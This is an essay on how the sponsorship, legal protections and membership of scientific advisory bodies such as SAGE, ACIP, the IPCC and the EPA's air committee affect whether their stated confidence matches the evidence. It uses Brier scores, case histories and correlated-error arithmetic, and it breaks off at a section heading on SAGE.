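# How the design of scientific advisory bodies affects whether their confidence matches the evidence

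## What advisory bodies do and what appropriate confidence means

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts who assess evidence for a decision-maker but have no power to decide. It may be called a committee, panel, board or working party. Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees*, add that the advice must rest mainly on research from the natural or social sciences, which excludes research ethics boards. Governments, international organisations and private companies all commission such advice. Standing bodies are permanent and have fixed rules, while ad hoc bodies are created by a minister for a single question or crisis and dissolve when it is over.

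Hoffman and colleagues divide the life of an advisory body into six stages. A sponsor establishes the body and then selects its members, who decide which considerations matter most, collect and assess the research, and produce advice. A secretariat, the staff who organise the work, often drafts the text. The body delivers its advice through formal reports and less formal channels such as briefings, the sponsor may or may not act on it, and finally someone evaluates the body's performance. Sponsors may also have political aims. Hoffman and colleagues summarise a study by Gopinathan and colleagues, who interviewed 35 senior staff of the World Health Organization and heard that it sets up committees both to meet technical needs and to promote political messages.

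Four bodies illustrate the range. The UK government convenes its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) in crises such as pandemics, and the members change with the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps standing advisory committees of outside experts, who discuss drugs, vaccines and devices in public and often vote, though the agency may overrule them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, has hundreds of scientists assess published climate research every few years and use graded terms to state their confidence in their findings. The newest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

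If a scientific advisory body tells a minister that a cattle disease is unlikely to spread to people, the minister needs to know how unlikely, and whether experts who make such judgments tend to be right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between an adviser's stated confidence and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated adviser gives claims an 80% chance of being true, about 80% of them prove true. Overconfident advisers state more certainty than their record or the evidence supports, and underconfident advisers state less. Overconfidence is much more common. In a 2025 guide to the subject, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, cites a review of several hundred studies in which people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points, as when they are 70% sure but right 55% of the time.

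Professional training does not remove the gap. The same guide repeats a comparison between US weather forecasters and nine physicians who made over 1,500 judgements about whether patients had pneumonia. When the physicians were 80% sure, they were right about 20% of the time. When the forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The Behavioural Insights Team attributed the difference to feedback, because forecasters learn within hours whether they were right and doctors often wait far longer. That is plausible, but the two groups also differ in other ways. A doctor who misses pneumonia may lose a patient, and so has a reason to suspect it too often.

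An adviser can be well calibrated without being accurate or informative. Someone who knows little about a subject, claims to be 55% sure of each answer and gets 55% of them right has perfect calibration but poor accuracy. An adviser who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is also perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but gives no help in telling which ones. Statisticians therefore want forecasts to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration, where "sharp" means close to 0 or 100%. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) repeats this principle.

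The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the two in one number. Let *p* be the probability that an adviser assigns to a claim, and let *y* be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all claims, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

Suppose a committee makes ten claims, gives each a 90% probability, and seven prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.25. Had the committee said 70% each time, each true claim would have added 0.09 and each false one 0.49, for a total of 2.10 and a better score of 0.21. Saying 50% each time would also have scored 0.25, so by this measure the overconfident committee did no better than one that claimed no knowledge either way.

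An adviser cannot expect to improve her score by reporting a probability she does not believe. If she believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, her expected score is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains. This matters for committees, whose members may have other reasons to sound more or less sure than they are.

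Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score separates into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the adviser separates claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely. Uncertainty depends only on the share of claims that prove true, which is 0.7 in the example, giving 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is zero in the example because the committee gave every claim the same probability. Poor calibration adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 to the overconfident committee's score.

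Another committee might give 100% to five of the ten claims, all of which prove true, and 40% to the other five, two of which prove true. It is as well calibrated as the committee that said 70% throughout, but its score is 0.12, and its sponsor has learned which claims to rely on. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* counts a forecast as useful only if resolution exceeds reliability. The committee that said 70% ten times fails that test despite being perfectly calibrated.

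### False reassurance: the BSE case

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in cattle in 1986. In April 1988 ministers appointed a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise on the implications for animals and people. That July, before the working party had made any recommendations, ministers banned the feeding of ruminant protein to cattle and other ruminants because they thought contaminated feed was the probable source. The working party reported in February 1989. According to the government's statement to the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard, it concluded that the risk of transmission to humans "appears remote" and that any effect on human health was therefore "most unlikely".

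The working party also warned that if it had judged these likelihoods wrongly, the implications would be extremely serious, and it advised against using certain cattle offal in baby food. It was optimistic largely because scrapie, a related disease, had been present in British sheep for some two centuries without any known harm to people. Nobody yet knew whether BSE would behave the same way.

In 1990 the government set up a standing committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which advised that year that British beef was safe to eat. Its advice assumed that slaughterhouses removed the brain, spinal cord and other tissues most likely to carry the infection, as the law by then required, but some did this badly. Ministers and officials went on saying that beef was safe, often without mentioning that its safety depended on removing these tissues. Meanwhile the scrapie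 analogy had weakened, because in May 1990 vets reported a spongiform encephalopathy in a domestic cat, the first known case in that species. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans, had appeared in ten people and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The new disease went on to kill 178 people in the UK.

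The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by Lord Phillips, examined what officials and scientists had done up to that day. It concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, so they worried most about an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake. It also found that ministers and officials had cited the Southwood report for years as though it were settled science, when the working party had offered a provisional opinion.

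The outcome alone cannot show whether the working party was itself overconfident. "Remote" does not specify a probability, and even a risk correctly judged to be one in fifty comes true one time in fifty. The stronger criticism is that confidence in later public statements stayed high or rose while the evidence for it got worse, and that those statements came to leave out the warning about being wrong. Better calibration among Southwood's members would not have prevented that.

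### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists can also make the opposite error and put too little confidence in an alarming finding. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists tend to do this, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, scientists see restraint and dispassion as marks of a good scientist, so they demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one. Statistical convention adds to this tendency because it guards more strictly against false positives than against missing real effects.

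The evidence comes mostly from comparing IPCC projections with later measurements. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than in any of the models used in the 2007 report.

That 2007 report also shows how a committee arrives at the milder number. Satellites and field teams had found parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models simulated. The committee could have used the models with a warning attached, offered rough estimates by simpler methods, or presented its total as a probable lower bound. Instead, it left any future acceleration of ice flow out of the figures and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with caveats. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.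 Several members told Brysse and colleagues that the range was the best judgement possible at the time, which may be so. But the committee's caution would have left a reader who took the range at face value too sure that the sea would not rise by a metre.

Fear of a false alarm is part of the explanation. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Late winter was warmer than they expected, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until there was "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many recent IPCC scenarios were worse than the published ones. But political attack cannot be the whole cause. Brysse and colleagues point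 to the geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry had a stake in the question.

The climate record only partly supports the thesis. Brysse and colleagues concede that they looked at a small share of climate projections, and the comparisons they use draw on overlapping data. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than followed, its later temperature projections were roughly right, and its view on hurricanes was close to that of a separate expert group. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Harvard climate researcher Alexis Berg disputes the claim that the field got the pace of change badly wrong, and says its projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The thesis looks strongest for ice and sea level, where the models were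 weakest. Brysse and colleagues also suspect that the habit is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone, but they leave this question for further research.

Officials in the BSE case were too confident in a reassuring conclusion, while scientists in the sea-level case were not confident enough in a worrying one. Both errors meant the public heard less about the danger, so a sponsor cannot correct for both by asking its advisers to be more cautious. The sponsor also has to specify what they should be cautious about and who would bear the consequences of that caution.

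### Why few bodies know their own record

A weather service can score its forecasts every week, but an advisory body may issue only a handful of important claims in a year. Many of them use words such as "remote" that nobody can score, and some are about events decades away. Having so few claims makes it hard to judge whether a committee's confidence is appropriate. If its 90% claims come true nine times in ten in the long run, seven or fewer out of ten will still come true about 7% of the time by chance, so the bad result in the worked example would not prove overconfidence. Even with a hundred independent claims, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. And a committee's claims are seldom independent, because several may rest on the same model or analogy and be wrong together.

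Advice can also change the outcome it describes. If a committee warns that hospitals will run out of beds, and the government closes schools in response, there may be enough beds and nobody will know whether the warning was right. When the FDA follows a committee's advice and refuses a drug, few patients ever take it, so there is little chance to observe the harm the members feared. Climate scientists face a similar difficulty because they make projections for several paths of future emissions and the world follows only one.

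A score is therefore not enough to judge the calibration of most bodies. Assessors also have to consider whether the evidence available at the time supported the certainty that the experts expressed, as Phillips and his colleagues did. This takes far more work than computing an average, and assessors usually know the outcome, which makes the right answer look more obvious than it was.

There is less research on how to design these bodies than their number would suggest. In *An Overview of Systematic Reviews to Inform the Institutional Design*, Behdinan, Gunn and colleagues (2018) tried to collect every systematic review on the design of scientific advisory committees. A systematic review is a survey of studies that follows a declared search method. They searched seven databases and found 1,895 records, of which two qualified. Experts in the field supplied four more. The six reviews cover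 444 primary studies. Three rated low and three moderate on a standard eleven-point checklist for the quality of reviews.

Behdinan and colleagues recommend groups of six to twelve, because smaller groups gave less reliable results and the gains from adding members shrank beyond twelve. Groups that mixed specialties generally did better than single-specialty groups, which tended towards extreme choices after discussion, though mixed groups did less well on technically demanding material. The evidence did not settle whether to give more weight to the members with the most expertise. One of the reviews, on panels of doctors who make diagnoses together, favoured larger panels, which is somewhat at odds with the recommended maximum of twelve.

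Nearly all of this research comes from medicine and covers clinical guidelines, diagnosis, trial monitoring and patient involvement. Behdinan and colleagues' list of what each review assessed does not include whether stated confidence matched results. Hoffman and colleagues call the literature "sparse and scattered" and found that most of the relevant work on advisory committees consists of case studies and opinion pieces. There is better-controlled evidence on separate parts of the process, such as how people combine estimates or how they behave when they vote in turn, but much of it comes from people who were not serving on an advisory body at the time.

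## Who creates the body, pays for it and can dismiss its members

A government that wants a particular answer from its scientists can usually influence their advice without editing the report. It can choose the committee's members, decide what to ask them, supply the officials who prepare their papers, set the budget and close the committee down. Any of these powers can change how confident the published advice is, even if every member says what she thinks.

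Choosing the members matters most, because it affects how strongly their agreement supports a conclusion. Suppose 60% of qualified experts would back a policy if it worked, and 40% would back it if it did not. A minister draws ten of them by lot, and eight back the policy. If they judge independently, that result is about eleven times as likely when the policy works as when it does not. The ratio is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁶, where the exponent is the eight in favour minus the two against. A reader who was 50% sure that the policy works should now be about 92% sure. But if the minister picked those eight because they already backed the policy, the reader should still be at 50%, even though the report might be identical, because he could have found eight such people whether or not the policy worked.

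A sponsor can also narrow the questions an advisory body is asked. Holly Jarman and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared pandemic advice in the UK, France and Germany. According to Research Professional News, they found that the UK government mainly asked SAGE how different policies would affect the spread of the virus and the load on the health service, and showed little interest in social scientists' advice on behaviour or trade-offs. The government also wrote SAGE's terms of reference, chose its members and provided its secretariat, and the government's own chief scientific adviser chaired the group. SAGE could have given perfectly calibrated forecasts of hospital admissions and still left ministers too sure of a policy, because nobody had asked it about the downsides of closing schools.

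The wording of a question can have the same effect. In *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk describes what happened after swine flu killed an army recruit in New Jersey in February 1976. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) consulted its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside vaccine experts. The members could only guess at the chance of a pandemic, and at first they recommended making a vaccine but not giving it to anyone. The CDC's director then telephoned them to ask whether they would oppose vaccinating every citizen within three months, and none said they would. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. A member who put the chance of a pandemic at 5% and one who put it at 50% could both honestly decline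 to object, so the unanimous result gave almost no information about the members' confidence.

A funder can end a study before it produces a report. In August 2017 the US Interior Department told the National Academies, a private body that assembles expert committees for the government, to stop work on a $1 million study of the health risks of surface coal mining. The department cited a review of its budget. It had not changed the committee's membership or its text, and the committee never issued a report.

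### Standing and ad hoc bodies

Governments can use all of these powers more easily on a new committee than on an old one. Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bespoke science* that this is why so many governments set up ad hoc committees during the Covid-19 pandemic when they already had public health agencies. They work in the tradition of public choice, which assumes that politicians and scientists respond to the same motives as everybody else. In a crisis, a national government has to act under uncertainty and wants to keep its options open, so it values control over what the experts say. A standing agency has staff and habits that today's ministers did not choose. Ministers can pick an ad hoc committee's members, write its mandate and start again if the advice is unwelcome. To control the advice, they need either members who broadly agree with the government or a mandate narrow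 enough to keep less reliable members off awkward subjects.

*Bespoke scapegoats* (Koppl, Pronin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, puts more emphasis on how a committee with an official name makes a good target for blame if the policy fails. It also describes the country cases at length. In Italy, a committee dominated by epidemiologists and infectious disease specialists shaped the national decrees, while a separate group of economic and social experts had no direct effect on them. In Poland, 13 of the 17 members of the prime minister's Medical Council resigned in January 2022, protesting that the government ignored their recommendations. A week later the prime minister replaced the council with another of 29 members. President Biden announced his Covid board before he had named any White House staff. In Uganda, the government used pandemic measures as cover for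 repression in areas that supported the opposition.

Sweden is the exception because it relied on its existing Public Health Agency. Koppl and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the governing coalition, which was bound by a 73-point agreement with two other parties. A narrow committee would have offended one of the partners, and nobody could have predicted what a broad one would advise. Swedish law also bars ministers from directing agencies, so the agency's head epidemiologist was hard to overrule.

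Poland is the best evidence for the theory, but it fits only partly. The members publicly turned against the government, which docile appointees should rarely do under the theory, and the replacement council was broader than the first. The other cases are weaker. SAGE existed before the pandemic, and the UK had mobilised it nine times since 2009, according to the Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020). It is closer to a permanent arrangement with changeable members. The American and Ugandan task forces consisted largely of officials and politicians, whom a new president would replace anyway. Koppl and colleagues call their design exploratory, and they drew their hypotheses from the same six countries they use as evidence.

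Governments also have innocent reasons to set up an ad hoc body. Ministers can appoint one in days and choose people who know the problem. *There Is No One Truth*, by Braun, Sell and colleagues, notes that German policymakers turned to such committees under uncertainty and urgency. Recruiting members for ACIP used to take about two years, which is too slow for an epidemic. Standing bodies suit questions that keep coming back. ACIP replaced a series of ad hoc committees in 1964, as the number of vaccines grew.

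The chief advantage of a standing body for calibration is that it still exists when the results come in. An ad hoc committee has usually dissolved before anyone can compare its claims with events, so its members get no feedback as a group and the next sponsor has no record to consult. But a standing body also develops interests of its own. *Bureaucratic science* (2025) examines messages between senior US health officials and scientists, finds gaps between their private doubts and their public statements on Covid-19, and attributes those gaps partly to a wish to protect influence and resources. In the BSE case, ministers took unwarranted reassurance from both a standing body and an ad hoc one.

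### Protections against the sponsor

Staggered terms make it slower for a sponsor to fill a body with allies. The German Council of Economic Experts has five members who serve five years each, and one term ends every year. A new government that fills each vacancy with an ally gets a majority only at the third vacancy. Members appointed by different governments are also less likely to share one government's hopes.

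Fixed terms protect advisers only if the sponsor cannot end them early. If members can be dismissed only for cause, such as misconduct or persistent absence, a member can put a risk at 20% without losing her seat, even if the minister would prefer to hear 5%. The drawback is that a poor adviser stays until her term ends. Few advisory bodies have such a rule, and US officials can generally dismiss the advisers they appoint at any time.

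Some bodies can choose their own questions. The UK's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, set up in 1970, chose most of its own subjects. In 1983 it recommended a move to unleaded petrol, and ministers accepted the same day. Such a body can report a danger that its sponsor would prefer not to raise. It can also spend years on subjects that require no decision from ministers, and its sponsor can still abolish it. In 2010 the government announced that it would close the commission as part of a reduction in the number of public bodies, and the commission closed in 2011.

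Independent funding and staff would have protected the coal study. The National Academies choose their own committee members, but federal agencies pay for much of the work, one contract at a time. A multi-year grant that the sponsor cannot withdraw during a study would be safer. Independent staff matter because whoever writes the first draft usually decides which uncertainties the members discuss. Drafters who depend on the ministry for promotion may leave out doubts that the members then have to restore.

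The most radical protection is to let members choose their successors. JASON, which elects its own members, is a group of a few dozen scientists, many of them physicists. Since 1960 they have spent part of each summer working on technical questions, often secret ones, for the Pentagon and other US agencies. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that was then the main sponsor, wanted to choose three new members. JASON refused and DARPA ended the contract, but another Pentagon office took it over within months. The Pentagon dropped the group again in 2019, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons took over as sponsor. JASON kept its independence because it could find another sponsor, which most advisory committees cannot do. However, nobody holds its members accountable for whom they admit, and people tend to admit people like themselves.

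### What US law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the best-known attempt to write such protections into general law. It covers most groups that include outsiders and advise a federal agency or the president. Each committee needs a public charter, which lapses after two years unless the government renews it. Meetings are normally open, with advance notice and public minutes. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform. The agency must also guard against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members.

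The Act leaves the sponsor a good deal of control, though. A federal officer must approve every agenda and attend every meeting, and nothing in the Act stops an agency from dismissing members.

Judges have enforced the rules on openness more readily than the rule on balance, because for decades they disagreed about whether "fairly balanced" was a standard a court could apply. Two decisions in 2020 made the balance rule easier to enforce. A federal district judge in Washington halted a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The First Circuit federal appeals court held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* that courts could review whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had kept its committees balanced.

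The more legal weight a legislature gives to advice, the stronger a government's argument that it must control the people who give it. In 2025 the US Supreme Court remarked that a task force on preventive medicine had stopped being an advisory committee once Congress made its recommendations binding on insurers, and it held that the health secretary could remove the task force's members at will. Insurers must also cover the vaccines that ACIP recommends once the CDC adopts its advice, so Judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, told both sides in a lawsuit over ACIP to address whether the Act still applied to the committee. They agreed that it did.

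### The UK drugs council and the EPA's air-quality advisers

The UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had strong formal protections. Parliament created it in 1971, ministers must consult it before they reclassify a drug, and it may give advice without being asked. In 2008 it advised the government to leave cannabis in class C, the least serious category, and in early 2009 to move ecstasy from class A to class B. Ministers rejected both recommendations, as they were entitled to do.

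On 30 October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt. In a lecture that had just been published, Nutt had ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and criticised ministers' use of the evidence. Johnson said Nutt could not advise the government and campaign against its policy at the same time. Nutt's supporters replied that he was a scientist lecturing on his own subject. Five other members resigned within a fortnight, and Nutt later founded a rival committee.

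In March 2010 the government published new principles that promised advisers academic freedom and asked ministers to give reasons for rejecting advice. A year later Parliament dropped the rule that the council must include members from listed professions such as medicine and chemistry, which gave ministers more freedom in choosing members. Johnson had left the council's advice unchanged, but he had shown the remaining members that they could lose their posts for stating their confidence in public. It is hard to know whether they wrote more cautiously afterwards.

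The effect on advice is easier to see at the EPA. The agency must consult a seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee when it reviews its pollution limits. In October 2017 its administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA grants from all of the agency's advisory committees, saying they were not independent of the agency, but he did not bar scientists paid by industry. A year later his successor, Andrew Wheeler, filled the air committee with new members and disbanded the panel of about twenty specialists that had been helping it review fine particles, or soot. In 2019 the committee told Wheeler that it lacked some of the expertise it needed, and he gave it a pool of consultants instead of restoring the panel. That December most of the committee's members advised him to keep the annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

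Courts struck down Pruitt's rule in 2020 because the EPA had not properly explained it, but the committee had already delivered its advice. In March 2021 a new administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed all the members of the committee and of the agency's main science board. His appointees to the committee reviewed the limit again. In 2022 they all agreed that 12 was too high, and most favoured a limit between 8 and 10. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed the members of both bodies.

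This is close to a natural experiment, because the same agency put nearly the same question to two committees appointed by opposing administrations. The committees read much the same literature but differed greatly in their confidence. New studies appeared between the two reviews, but they probably explain only part of the change, since the EPA's own staff had concluded by January 2020 that the evidence cast doubt on the old limit. The comparison does not establish which committee was better calibrated. However, an outsider could have guessed each committee's advice from who appointed it, and advice that can be predicted this way carries little information.

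### The vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, saying that a clean sweep would restore public trust. His department added that the new administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028, because of the staggered terms that were meant to protect members. Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. The new committee voted to stop recommending flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. It also voted to leave Covid-19 vaccination to individual decisions and, by 8 votes to 3, to do the same for the hepatitis B dose at birth when the mother tests negative. In January 2026 officials bypassed the new committee and cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from seventeen to eleven.

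The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, ruled on 16 March that they were likely to win. The usual search for members had involved a wide call for candidates, references, ethics forms and review by a steering committee. Kennedy's search had taken less than four months even on the most generous view. Murphy found that only six of the committee's fifteen members had any meaningful experience of vaccines. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and that their clinical and research backgrounds varied widely. Murphy accepted that many were experts in some field, but held that a committee on vaccines can balance points of view only among people who know about vaccines. He blocked 13 appointments and left in place the two newest members, whose qualifications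 he had not examined. He did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence.

The ruling did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. Congress had named ACIP in the laws on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans' care and free vaccines for children, and this protection, which lists of this kind rarely include, held up better than the balance rule. Murphy concluded that the CDC therefore could not change its schedule without consulting the committee, and he suspended the January cuts and the three votes. The government chose not to appeal against that part of the order. It appealed only to lift the block on the 13 appointees, and Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained on its behalf that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

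*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the three judges at the appeal hearing on 6 October doubted the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. ACIP had not met since March, and the government said it feared that a court would block any new members too. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), published on 10 November by a medical society that is among the plaintiffs, lists questions that have gone without federal advice, including whether to give babies an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. It also describes a new charter from June 2026 that narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines. The health department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December. In December 2025, the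 government repealed the regulation that required agencies to write a plan for keeping each committee balanced.

Nine months after the dismissals, the courts stopped a committee they thought unqualified, but they could not replace it with a qualified one. The United States had no working vaccine committee for most of 2026.

### Neutral advice, useful advice and elected governments

Protections like these assume that scientists can give advice without taking sides, which Pamuk doubts. She argues that the public expects advisers to be both neutral about values and useful to the government, and that these expectations conflict. A committee can't say whether evidence is sufficient without knowing what it has to be sufficient for. She points out that SAGE hardly considered a lockdown in early 2020, partly because members, who had not been told what values to apply, guessed that it would be politically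 unacceptable.

Suppose needless action does 1 unit of harm and failure to act on a real danger does 9. If the danger has probability *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from acting and 9*p* from waiting, so acting is better once *p* passes 10%. For someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two committees that both put the probability at 20% could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the evidence is sufficient, because they weigh the mistakes differently.

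The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should state the probability and leave the threshold to whoever has to decide. Richard Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability, such as 20%, is itself a judgement that the evidence is good enough. That is true, but choosing between 20% and 25% matters far less than choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", and a sponsor can check a stated probability against later events.

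Caution is a harder problem when advisers add it without saying so. Kurtulmuş (2026), in *Science-Based Policymaking*, imagines a city considering new sea defences. Climate scientists estimate the chance of damaging floods at 15% but report 18% to be careful. Economists estimate the damage at $125 million but report $150 million for the same reason. The city multiplies the two reported figures and expects a loss of $27 million, when the best estimates imply about $19 million. Each team was only moderately cautious, but the combined figure is more than 40% too high. Only the body that combines the evidence can notice this, so it needs a mandate that covers all the parts.

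If advice cannot be free of values, elected governments have a real case for choosing their advisers, because voters can remove ministers but not professors. A minister needs advisers who will help her pursue the aims she was elected on, and the sitting members may have been appointed by a government that voters have just removed. A committee that chooses its own members, as JASON does, could keep favouring one school of thought for decades.

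Voters judge a government partly by what it did with the advice it had, as Kurtulmuş points out. If ministers can also decide what the advice says, by replacing anyone who disagrees, voters can no longer judge the government this way. The democratic case for ministerial control therefore supports letting ministers fill seats as they fall vacant, set questions and openly reject advice, as the UK government did over cannabis, but not dismiss members for their answers. Koppl and colleagues propose that legislatures vet the members of ad hoc bodies to keep the range of views broad. That would help most where the opposition has a say in the vetting, and least where the minister's party has enough votes to approve anyone the minister proposes.

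## Choosing members: shared errors, range of expertise and conflicts of interest

Even when a minister has no wish to steer the advice, appointing many of the most eminent people in the field works less well than one would expect, because eminence is a weak guide to good judgement and extra members add little if they make the same mistakes as the others.

### Why averaging estimates helps

Suppose three experts estimate how many thousand people a new disease will put in hospital. They say 10, 20 and 30, and the true figure turns out to be 25. Their average is 20, which misses by 5, so its squared error is 25. Individually the experts missed by 15, 5 and 5, and their squared errors average 91.7. The group does better because its members disagreed. Their estimates lay 10, 0 and 10 away from their own average, and the squares of those distances average 66.7, which is exactly the difference:

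squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

25 = 91.7 − 66.7

For any set of estimates, the squared error of the group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates, which is their average squared distance from the group's average. Each expert's error is her distance from the group's average plus that average's distance from the truth. Squaring these sums and averaging them removes the cross terms, because the experts' distances above and below the group's average cancel out. The spread cannot be negative, so the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the members' average squared error.

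Disagreement has no value in itself, though. If an expert who says 40 replaces the one who said 20, the average squared error rises to 158.3, because she misses by 15 instead of 5. But the spread rises to 155.6, so the group's squared error falls to 2.8. A replacement who said 0 would add as much spread, yet the group's squared error would rise to 136.1, because he would be wrong in the same direction as the group already was. A sponsor therefore gains most from members whose mistakes are likely to offset those of the others, even if they are not the best individual judges.

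### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how quickly the benefit of extra experts runs out when they share errors. Let each expert's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average of *n* experts then has variance (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For *k* independent experts it would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

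*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A panel of 40, the size of the UN's new panel on AI, is equivalent to 40/12.7, or about 3, independent experts if ρ is 0.3. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 40/20.5, or about 2. Appointing more people hardly helps, because *k* can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten members with a correlation of 0.3 are already equivalent to 2.7 independent experts, while ten with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3, more than a panel of any size could reach at 0.3.

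Ignoring the correlation leads to severe overconfidence. Suppose a secretariat treats the 40 members' errors as independent and publishes a range that it expects to contain the truth 90% of the time. If ρ is really 0.3 and the errors follow a normal distribution, the range is about 3.6 times too narrow and will contain the truth only about 36% of the time.

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, that errors average out to zero in the long run, and that the panel's answer is a simple average. Real panels are less uniform. Two modellers from one institute may make nearly the same mistakes, while an economist on the same panel makes quite different ones. If every member errs in the same direction, for instance by always underestimating how far people will change their behaviour in an epidemic, averaging won't remove that error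 and the formula overstates the panel's accuracy.

Nobody has measured ρ for a body such as SAGE. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from other settings. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year, the average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures probably overstate the problem because they describe the forecasts, not the errors. Two perfect forecasters would always agree but would have no errors to share. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that experts in one field judge independently.

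### Where shared errors come from

In Broomell and Budescu's model, an expert forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, with some random error. Two experts' opinions become more alike as they weigh the evidence more similarly and, most of all, as the pieces of evidence become more closely correlated. Suppose one epidemiologist judges the growth of an epidemic only from hospital admissions and another only from positive tests. Although they use different methods, their judgements will have a correlation of 0.6 if admissions and tests do. In this model, careless experts agree less because their random errors differ, so a low correlation between members' opinions does not prove that a sponsor has chosen well.

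Experts in one discipline often had the same teachers, use the same methods and read each other's papers. They may also rely on the same model or analogy. Southwood's working party was reassured by the long history of scrapie in sheep, and a committee three times as large probably would have been too, because nobody had better evidence about BSE. To correct this kind of error, a sponsor needs someone who would start from different evidence.

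Members can also share errors because they share funders. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, a study of panels that define common diseases, reports that on a panel for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, three companies with drugs for it each had financial ties to 11 of the 12 members, including the chair. Funding can also slant the research before any committee reads it. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, reviewers with industry ties were five times as likely as others to report no link between sugary drinks and weight gain. A committee whose members had no industry ties could still repeat that error by relying on those reviews.

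### How SAGE found its members

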